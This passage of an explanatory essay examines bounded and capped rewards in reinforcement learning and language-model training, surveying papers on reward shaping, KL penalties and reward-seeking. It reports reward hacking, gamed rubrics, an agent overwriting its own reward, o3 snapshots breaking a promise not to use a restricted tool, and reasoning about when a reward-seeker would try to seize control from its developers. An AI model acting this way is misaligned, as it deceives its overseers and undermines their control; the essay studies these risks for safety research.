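The usual solution is to add a record of past reward to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the stock, an idea they trace to Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, who used it in 2011 to improve an agent's average return in its worst cases. If the stock is c and the agent receives a reward r, the new stock is

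c′ = (c + r)/γ

Without discounting, the stock is a running total. To represent a cap of 100, the designer starts the stock at −100 and uses the utility function f(x) = min(x, 0). An agent that has collected 60 points has a stock of −40. The sure 30 would raise the stock to −10. The gamble would either raise it to +40, which has utility 0, or leave it at −40, so the gamble's expected utility is −20. Both utilities are 100 lower than the earlier values of 90 and 80, so the agent again takes the sure 30.

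The division by γ keeps the stock in the same units as future rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 60 points on its first step. Its new stock is (−100 + 60)/0.9 = −44.4. It is 40 points short of the cap as measured at the start, but discounting has made later points worth less, so it needs a further return of 44.4. After t steps,

initial stock + total return = γ^t × (current stock + future return)

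The current state and stock therefore contain everything the agent needs. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies f(x) by the same number, so the factor γ^t doesn't affect the agent's choices, and the agent can use the same rule at every time step.

This does not work for every utility function. With a smooth function such as x/(x + 100), multiplying all outcomes by γ^t changes how the agent ranks gambles, so under discounting the agent would also have to track how many steps have passed. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that their method can optimise any expected utility when there is no discounting and the task has a fixed maximum length.

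Their method, called distributional dynamic programming, stores a whole distribution of future returns for every combination of state and stock. It then repeats the following steps:

1. For each action, it combines the possible rewards with the stored distributions for the states and stocks that may follow.
2. It adds the current stock to every possible return, applies f to each sum and takes the average.
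3. It stores the distribution for the action with the highest average.

In a task of at most n steps, n repetitions give the optimal result. In an endless discounted task, the error after n repetitions shrinks at least as fast as γ^n. This guarantee requires a limit on the slope of f, which the capped function meets because its slope never exceeds 1.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a deep learning agent on this principle and tested it in small grid worlds and in Pong. A single trained agent could reach a range of scores in Pong, depending on the target they set through its initial stock.

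Adding the stock to the state also lets the designer express a capped total as an ordinary sum of rewards. Without discounting, the designer can replace each reward with the change in utility it causes. With 60 points banked, a gain of 80 then gives a reward of only 40, because the cap blocks the rest. The gamble is worth 20 and the sure option 30. This reward depends only on the points gained and the stock, but the state space is larger, since the agent must learn what to do in every position for every amount it might have banked.

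### Linear and exponential utilities

For some utility functions, the agent doesn't need to know how much it has banked. Suppose a sure past gain of c never changes the agent's choices. Then u(x + c) must rank all gambles over x exactly as u(x) does. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so

u(x + c) = a × u(x) + b

where a and b can depend on c but not on x. The slope of u at x + c is therefore a times its slope at x, wherever x is. If a is 1 for every c, the slope is constant and u is a straight line. Otherwise, the slope grows or shrinks by the same factor over every interval of the same length, which makes u an exponential curve.

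Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove a more general result for undiscounted tasks of fixed length. They consider an agent that plans backwards from the last step and chooses each action only by the distribution of future returns. They assume that small changes in this distribution cause small changes in its value under the goal, but not that the goal is an expected utility. The agent can optimise the goal exactly only if the ranking of two distributions never reverses when both are mixed with the same third distribution, or when the same amount is added to every return. The first property leads to expected utility, and the second limits the utility function to linear and exponential forms.

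Storing whole distributions, as C51 does, therefore does not by itself extend the range of goals an agent can optimise exactly. Marthe and colleagues think such methods help in other ways, for example by making learning more stable. Ávila Pires and colleagues do extend the range, by adding the stock to the state.

Among the functions that remain, an increasing exponential can have an upper bound. An example is

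u(x) = 1 − e^(−kx)

with a positive k, the same type of curve that describes a discounting agent's attitude to its lifespan. With k = 0.02, 30 points for sure have a utility of 0.451 and an even chance of 80 has 0.399. If the agent has already banked 60 points, these become 0.835 and 0.819. The difference shrinks, but the agent still takes the sure 30, as it would with any other amount in the bank.

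This consistency has several drawbacks. One is that the agent is equally cautious no matter how many points it already has. At k = 0.02, it always prefers 35 points for sure to a 50% chance of any gain, however large. The capped agent, by contrast, is cautious only when its total could reach the cap.

If rewards can be negative, the exponential function also has no lower bound, and it falls extremely fast as losses grow. At k = 0.02, the agent would give up about 9,300 points to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000. The agent is risk-averse about gains, but a large enough loss can outweigh everything else, however unlikely it is. Liu and Koenig's example in which every policy had an expected utility of minus infinity also used an exponential function.

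The exponential function loses its special status under discounting, because the agent's choices now depend on the time step, though still not on its past rewards. After t steps, the return is the past return plus γ^t times the future return, so the agent treats the future as if k had shrunk to γ^t × k. At γ = 0.99, a k of 0.02 falls to about 0.007 after 100 steps. An agent that preferred a sure 30 to an even chance of 80 at the start now prefers the gamble.

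Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, note that directly optimising the exponential of the discounted return can produce policies that change over time and time-inconsistent behaviour. For example, an agent that applies the original k afresh at every step would plan at the start to take the gamble at step 100, but would take the sure 30 when it got there.

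### Rewards the agent cannot affect

The objection that a timid agent's choices depend on facts it cannot change applies to an agent whose total reward is capped, because it cannot change its past rewards. The 60 points it has already earned reduce the value of further points, just as happy lives in a distant galaxy reduced the value of new ones.

The table shows which kinds of unaffected reward can change the agent's choices, assuming no discounting. In the last column, the unaffected reward arrives only in some cases, and the payoffs of the agent's options depend on whether it does.

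| Method | Sure reward in the past | Sure reward in the future | Uncertain reward linked to the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility of the total | No | No | No |
| Exponential utility of the total | No | No | Yes |
| Cap on the total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Squashing at every update | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-range network that is too narrow | No | Yes | Yes |

Squashing at every update removes the influence of past rewards but not later ones, so 1,000 points made the agent gamble when they came after its choice and had no effect when they came before it. A narrow fixed range can also let later rewards affect the choice, because a large sure reward pushes every option to the top of the range and makes them look equal.

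An exponential agent ignores an uncertain reward that is independent of what the options pay, because the reward scales the differences between their expected utilities by the same factor, but a reward linked to those payoffs can change its choice. Suppose an agent with k = 0.02 will receive a bonus of 2,000 points with probability 0.999, whatever it does. One option adds a million points if the bonus arrives, and another adds a single point if it does not. The bonus alone brings utility so close to its upper bound that the million points add only about 4 × 10^−18 in expectation. The single point adds about 0.00002, so the agent chooses it. This is the same kind of bet on an unlikely case that Beckstead and Thomas described with the faked historical records. An agent with linear utility would take the million points, but its utility has no upper bound unless something else, such as discounting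 or a fixed lifetime, limits the return.

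## Bounded reward scores in language-model training

Many of the difficulties with squashed and capped returns arise because an agent collects many rewards over time. A language model in training usually gets only one reward per answer, at the end. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe the standard set-up in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An episode is one answer, and it ends when the model outputs a stop token or reaches a maximum length. Rewards before the end are typically 0. Because answers are finite, γ is usually 1.

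The return of an answer is then its score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, so does every return, however long the answer is. In this setting, a limit on each reward does limit the return, because only one reward can differ from 0.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

For many prompts, no program can check whether an answer is good. Developers instead train a reward model on human judgments, then train the language model on its scores, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns a score r for each answer such that

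probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, explain that developers typically build the reward model by adding a linear layer to a language model. The output of a linear layer has no built-in limit. A gap of 20 therefore brings twice as much extra reward as a gap of 10, although the predicted preference barely changes.

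A reward model is most reliable for answers similar to those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer y with probability π₀(y) and the trained model gives it with probability π(y), the objective is

average score − β × average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

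where both averages run over the trained model's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the trained model always gives an answer that used to have probability p, the KL divergence is ln(1/p). This is 4.6 when p is 1%, and about 347 for an answer of 500 tokens that each had a probability of 1/2. The penalty has no fixed limit, even if the score has one.

A bounded score still limits the penalty that the best policy can incur. With scores between 0 and 1, the starting model gets at least 0 and incurs no penalty, so the best policy's penalty is at most 1. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so the odds between two answers can change by a factor of at most e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but about 10^87 at β = 0.005, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

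The penalty also makes the objective inconsistent with expected utility theory. Suppose the starting model gives each of two equally good answers half the time. Always giving one of them incurs a penalty of β × ln 2, while continuing to choose at random incurs none. The objective therefore ranks the mixture above either answer alone, which violates the independence axiom, so no utility function over answers can represent it.

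### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty protects a model from errors in its reward scores. It treats each score as the true quality of the answer plus an error. The protection depends on whether the scores have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

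If the starting model's scores have a heavy upper tail, for example if they exceed t with probability 1/t³, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting model is arbitrarily close to zero. The policy copies the starting model almost all the time, but slightly raises the probability of answers with extremely high scores.

| Extreme score | Probability at the start | Probability after training | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
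|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1 in 100 | About 10 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10^−18 | 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10^−27 | 1 in 1 million | About 1,000 | 0.00005 |

If these extreme scores are errors, the answers are no better on average than before. This is the reckless agent's trade.

When scores are light-tailed, a model cannot greatly raise its average score with only a tiny KL divergence from the original model. If the probability of a score above t were e^(−t), using occasional answers that score 1,000 to raise the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the score is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true quality without limit. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

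They also tested two open-source reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring sequences found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The theorem therefore describes a risk for future reward models more than a known fault of these two.

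A language model has only finitely many possible answers of limited length, so their reward scores have a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution heavy-tailed if it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution up to sufficiently large values. A bound that exists only because the number of answers is finite offers no more protection than any other very high bound.

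They point out that a tight bound does prevent the problem. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits a policy's gain to the square root of half its KL divergence. A divergence of 0.0001 therefore allows a gain of at most about 0.007.

The bound must apply to each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a sigmoid to the average score. In the last row of the table, the average is about 1,000, so its sigmoid is almost exactly 1. The model can then improve the objective only by lowering the penalty, which it can do by behaving like the starting model nearly all the time. If the sigmoid applied to each score, one extreme answer in a million could add at most 0.000001 to the average.

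### Other penalties

Another way to discourage rare extreme answers is to change the penalty. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

ln of the average of (π(y)/π₀(y))²

where the average runs over the starting model's answers. Squaring the ratio makes it expensive to multiply the probability of any answer by a huge factor, even if the answer remains rare. For the three policies in the table, this divergence is about 11.5, 18.4 and 34.5, so it grows as the scores become more extreme, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, any fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the gain in average score.

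The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a small reward model to score answers during training and a stronger one as a proxy for true quality. To make the tails of the training scores heavier, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but can change the ranking of gambles between them. At a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 1 stays at 1, so a 1% chance of scoring 2, and otherwise 0, has a higher expected reward than a certain score of 1.

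With the KL penalty, the training score kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues made the tails heavy on purpose, so the experiment shows that Rényi penalties work when tails are heavy, but not how often heavy tails occur.

Miao and colleagues object to the KL penalty for a different reason. It restricts the probability of every token, which can block harmless improvements. They found that answers exploiting the reward model's errors tend to be outliers in its internal representation. They instead penalise answers according to how far they are, in that representation, from the starting model's typical answers.

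### The sigmoid experiments

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed the score itself. Their method takes one or more reference answers from the starting model and uses

reward = average of σ(score of the new answer − score of a reference answer)

The bounded reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer. It lies between 0 and 1 and is typically near 0.5 at the start of training, where the sigmoid is steepest. Raising the gap in scores from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, but raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003.

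Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. They compared their method with plain PPO and seven rivals. Four of the rivals transform the score:

- subtracting the running mean and dividing by the running standard deviation
- clipping the score to within one standard deviation of the running mean
- min-max scaling, which places the score between the lowest and highest seen so far
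- taking the logarithm of a sigmoid, relative to a high-scoring reference

The other three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates quality from length, and Reg adds a regularisation term to reward-model training. Each language model was trained for one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared its answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

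| Method | Range of the training reward | Win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 899 |
| Plain PPO | No limit | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Mean and standard deviation | No fixed limit | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | Moving window | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | Below 0, no lower limit | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Min-max scaling | 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| ODIN | No limit | 0.0% | 3,672 |
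| Reg | No limit | 0.0% | 1,868 |
| WARM | No limit | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Sigmoid with reference | 0 to 1 | 70.8% | 1,207 |

A language model trained with plain PPO kept getting higher scores from the reward model while its answers became useless. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, it wrote a string of technical and cosmic words with almost no meaning.

Clipping probably failed because its range moves with the scores, unlike the fixed range used for Atari games. If the mean score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the cap is 3. Once training has raised the mean to 10, the cap is about 11, so the model can keep gaining from higher scores. Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but a new record score only widens the scale, and the reward never exceeds 1. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings on the raw score, and lower ceilings reduced the damage.

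A fixed bound alone did not ensure good results. A sigmoid of the raw score, with no reference answer, did substantially worse than the version with one, although both range from 0 to 1. The zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary, so typical answers may lie on a flat part of the curve, where a better answer gets almost no extra reward. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

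The shape of the curve also affected training. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid, σ(3(x − 3)), where x is the gap in scores. Its slope at the start of training is several hundred times smaller than the ordinary sigmoid's, then rises abruptly. The model learned slowly at first, and later its training score rose while its answers got worse.

The ordinary sigmoid flattens roughly where the reward model becomes unreliable. The model's predicted preferences matched the judge's up to about 80%, but above that, higher predictions did not reliably mean better answers. A prediction of 80% corresponds to a gap of only 1.4, and any further increase in the gap can add at most 0.2 to the reward. In a second pass through the data, win rates declined for min-max scaling and WARM but held up for the sigmoid.

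Fu and colleagues also attribute the improvement to steadier training of PPO's value network, and they prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². At their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, whereas a single score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the limit explains little. They acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best model reached during training. Its main benefit is that good performance lasts longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

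### Why group normalisation weakens the sigmoid

The benefit was smaller under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO has no value network and instead normalises rewards using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for one prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under plain GRPO and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. With Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO finished slightly higher, at 84% compared with 81% with the sigmoid.

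Fu and colleagues suggest that the sigmoid helps less with GRPO because GRPO has no value network to destabilise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably also contributes. If three answers score 8, 9 and 10 points above the reference, their sigmoids differ by less than 0.0003, but GRPO normalises them to −1.37, 0.36 and 1.00. The raw scores would give −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Normalisation therefore undoes most of the sigmoid's flattening near the top, and training still strongly favours the highest score in the group.

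### Rewards of 0 or 1

For mathematics and programming tasks, a program can often check the model's output. It gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out that the expected undiscounted return is then the probability of success.

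With only two possible outcomes, the bound has no drawback in itself, because there is no enormous payoff for a timid agent to refuse or a reckless one to pursue. Every utility function that ranks success above failure also gives the same preferences, since any two such functions differ only in scale and starting point.

Group normalisation changes how the model trades off performance on one question against performance on another. In a group of eight answers with one correct, the correct answer gets a normalised score of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

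In large groups, if the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard deviation of its rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by this number makes training maximise 2 arcsin(√p) for each question, instead of p. This objective is also bounded, but an increase from 1% to 2% counts about four times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Training could therefore raise the success rate on one question from 1% to 2% even if this lowered the rate on another from 50% to 47%.

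A reward of 0 or 1 also gives no credit for partial success. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on AppWorld, where a task might be to move one phone alarm and switch off the others. An agent that forgets a single alarm gets 0, the same as one that does nothing. Their method reruns the task's checks after every turn, measures the change in the fraction passed, and adds half of that change to the turn's reward.

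The agent now gets many rewards, but their total is still bounded. The changes add up to the final fraction minus the initial one, so an agent that breaks something and repairs it gains nothing. The total is 1.5 for a success and less than 0.5 for a failure, however many turns the agent takes.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method completed 71.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 67.5% for the best method that used only the final outcome. With 35 billion parameters, the lead almost disappeared. Adding the final fraction to the score of the whole attempt did not reliably help. Ma and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits from learning which turn made progress.

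### Discounting as a preference for short answers

These returns are finite without discounting, but discounting makes shorter answers more valuable. If a correct answer earns 1 after K tokens of reasoning, its discounted return is γ^K. At γ = 0.999, this is 0.61 for 500 tokens and 0.37 for 1,000.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible probability of success and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. With a smaller γ, the best policy can be a less accurate one that gives shorter answers. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with 1,000-token answers and another succeeds 88% of the time with 500-token answers. The more accurate policy has the higher value at γ = 0.99999 (0.891 against 0.876), but the lower value at γ = 0.9999 (0.814 against 0.837).

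In their experiments, discounting cut the average answer of a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems from 218 tokens to 170, while accuracy stayed at 91%. On harder problems, the average length fell from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. Accuracy held steady partly because they chose γ by looking for the strongest discount that did not reduce accuracy in training.

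Ma and colleagues found that discounting reduced performance much more in AppWorld. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.95 per turn reduced the share of completed tasks by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points for models of 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. At γ = 0.95, the first turn gets 63% of the final reward in a successful 10-turn attempt but only 23% in a 30-turn one. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". The agents learned to take fewer turns, and their performance fell most on medium and hard tasks, which need more steps.

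These results are compatible with Ayoub and colleagues' theory, since 0.95 may be too low for such tasks. *IterResearch* (2025) used a γ of 0.995 for an agent that does long research tasks, and reports that attempts were 5.7% shorter on average. At that setting, the first turn of a 30-turn attempt keeps 86% of the final reward.

Another way to shorten answers is to subtract a small fixed penalty for each token. Ayoub and colleagues treat this as almost equivalent to discounting when the penalty is small, but the two methods differ for answers that fail. With discounting, a failed answer has a return of 0 at any length, so a model should keep trying as long as it has some chance of success. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, another 1,000 tokens reduce the return by 0.1, so the model should give up when its chance of success is below 10%. Without a maximum length, the fixed penalty would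 also remove the lower bound on the return.

### Good and excellent answers

Bounded scores can make training reject gambles as the timid agent does, whatever goals the trained model develops. Under Fu and colleagues' sigmoid, a safe style of answering that always scores 4 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.982. A bolder style that has a 95% chance of an arbitrarily high score and otherwise only matches the reference averages at most 0.975, so training favours the safe style. The objection about remote facts has less force here, because a score usually depends only on one prompt and the answer to it.

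A more common problem is that good and excellent answers get the same score. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Another language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Two answers that meet every criterion both get 1, even if one is much better.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors near the top of the scale do the most damage. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the probability of an answer scoring 1 by a factor 148 times larger than for an answer scoring 0.5, so the ranking of the best answers largely determines what the model learns. In the paper's calculations, a score that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly gives nearly the best possible result once the model has moved a moderate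 distance from its starting point.

They therefore asked a language model to compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that separate them. On health questions, the trained model's win rate against a stronger model rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the refined ones, and on finance questions it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. The same language model wrote the rubrics and judged the results, to rule out differences in taste. The reward still ran from 0 to 1, so the improvement came from finer distinctions within the same bound.

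Fu and colleagues responded to unreliable high scores by flattening the top of the reward scale, so that differences between high scores have less effect on training. This makes sense if those differences are mostly errors, but it discards useful information if they reflect real quality. Developers can tell which is the case only by checking high-scoring answers against some other judgment.

Even a detailed rubric can lose information when it reduces many criteria to one number. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that answers meeting different criteria can have the same total. Instead of using the total, they treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about a single underlying quality, and they report an average improvement of 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO.

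A model can also exploit a rubric without exceeding its maximum score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics it examined rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. During training, the share of "include" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and contained more false claims, although the analysis does not establish that the rubrics' imbalance caused these changes.

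## Whether trained agents inherit the bound

AIXI chooses its actions by calculating expected total reward, so a bound on total reward is a bound on its utility. A network trained with PPO does not do this calculation. The training program uses rewards to adjust the network's weights, and after training, a language model usually answers users without receiving any reward. A bound on reward therefore limits the model's utility only if training has made that utility depend on reward.

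### Reward as a training signal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He does not expect deep reinforcement learning to produce such agents by default.

He imagines a robot that puts trash in a bin. A person presses a button whenever it succeeds, and the program strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as "if there is trash ahead, grab it". Even if the robot later learns what the button does, training has never reinforced pressing it. If the robot cares about clearing trash, it can foresee that reinforcing button-pressing would make it clear less trash in future, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

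Value iteration is proven to converge to a policy with the highest possible return, but it does so by updating every state, however remote. Turner points out that a person whose brain learned by value iteration would have to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The guarantee does not carry over to real agents because they do not try everything, and a reward that an agent never receives cannot change its weights.

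Turner treats AIXI as an exception, and a later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. DQN is a plausible example, because it always picks the action with the highest estimated return. A DQN trained on clipped rewards with γ = 0.99 acts on a bounded goal wherever its estimates are accurate. But in an unfamiliar situation, the network may estimate a return of 1,000 even though no history is worth more than 100.

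### Why training may favour reward-seekers

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce reward-seekers, just as evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

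This reply is weaker when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose some wrong programs pass a coding agent's tests. On tasks the agent can't solve properly, it will score higher if it cares about passing the tests than if it cares about writing correct programs, so training favours caring about the tests.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that training may favour a single goal that applies in every context, because every context reinforces it. Suppose a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 1,000 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task gets 10 relevant updates, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 10,000. A language model has also learned about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't have to discover these concepts.

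In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, the less likely reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. Each tenfold drop in the initial probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and they tested it on several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction covers how common reward-seeking becomes, but not whether a reward-seeker's utility is bounded.

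### What the agent would inherit

Suppose the can-collecting robot gets a reward of 1 on any step when it bins at least one can, and γ = 0.99. If it never found two cans at once in training and never had to weigh a long delay, at least four goals would fit its training equally well. These goals would favor different choices if the robot had to choose between one can now and a 1 in 200 chance of either 1,000 cans at once or one can on each of the next 1,000 steps.

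| What the robot cares about | Value of a sure can | Chance of 1,000 cans at once | Chance of a can on each of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped reward, discounted | 1 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Capped reward, undiscounted | 1 | 0.005 | 5 |
| Number of cans, discounted | 1 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Number of cans, undiscounted | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Only the first robot inherits the full bound and refuses both gambles. The last robot has an unbounded utility function, even though its training reward was capped and discounted. Training could have corrected this only if it had included choices in which caring about extra or distant cans lowered the robot's return. A trained agent could also have a goal, such as having the office floor clear by the evening, that is bounded for reasons unrelated to the reward.

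Even an agent that seeks reward may seek a number that the designer did not bound. Redwood Research describes an agent that would overwrite the reward used to update its weights, even if the logged score stayed low. If this agent cares about the number after clipping, writing a billion is no better than writing 1, but if it cares about the number before clipping, it prefers a one-in-a-million chance of writing a billion to writing 1 for certain.

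Whether an agent's utility is bounded also depends on the length of an episode, which Redwood Research defines as the set of actions that share a reward and which need not match a single conversation. An agent that expects one score between 0 and 1 for its whole deployment has bounded utility, but adding up such scores over an unlimited number of tasks removes the upper bound. Redwood Research also considers agents that choose each action only for that action's own return. Because PPO clips the training signal separately for each action, such an agent may have slightly conflicting aims from one action to the next, and no single utility function need describe it.

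A bound would make a reward-seeker easier to bargain with. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that an agent's desire for reward may take few resources to satisfy, and that satisfying it leaves the agent with less to gain from disempowering its developers. Suppose an agent expects 99% of the highest possible utility, and a failed attempt to seize control of its reward would leave it with zero utility. It should then try only if its chance of success is above 99%. If success could bring 1,000 times as much utility as the developers offer, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough.

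### Experiments on reward-seeking

A model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the two motives by changing what a model believes:

1. They write synthetic articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards some feature of an answer, while users or OpenAI's leadership want the opposite.
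2. They write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, then give both copies the same tasks.
4. They subtract the feature's rate in the second copy from its rate in the first. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The second authority is necessary because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. Each copy trained on roughly 9,000 documents, or 20 million tokens, according to the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the authority it had learned to please.

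They then tested snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The features were harmless coding choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader more often as training went on, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

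| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and by nearly 70 in the late one. The late snapshot already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

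Models that had learned to cheat on tests gave mixed results. In one based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5 showed a much smaller change. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can evidently increase reward-seeking, but not in every model.

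There is less evidence about how far ahead reward-seekers look. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker*) trained a large model on 80 environments they knew it could exploit. The model became willing to misbehave for a high score on the current episode, but they found no evidence that it sought reward beyond that episode. An agent like this could inherit the bound on an episode's score.

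Højmark and colleagues' method does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification. The second kind could have any goal, including an unbounded one. Their experiments vary which behaviour the grader rewards but not how much reward it gives. They could test for a cap by instilling the belief that one coding style always earns 1 point and another earns 1,000 points in 1% of cases. A model that cares about the uncapped score should choose the second style, and one that cares about a reward capped at 1 should choose the first.

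### Measured preferences over time

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $100 now and another sum after a delay of one month to five years, then estimated the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices. Most recent models chose consistently, and the results changed little across 36 variations of the prompt.

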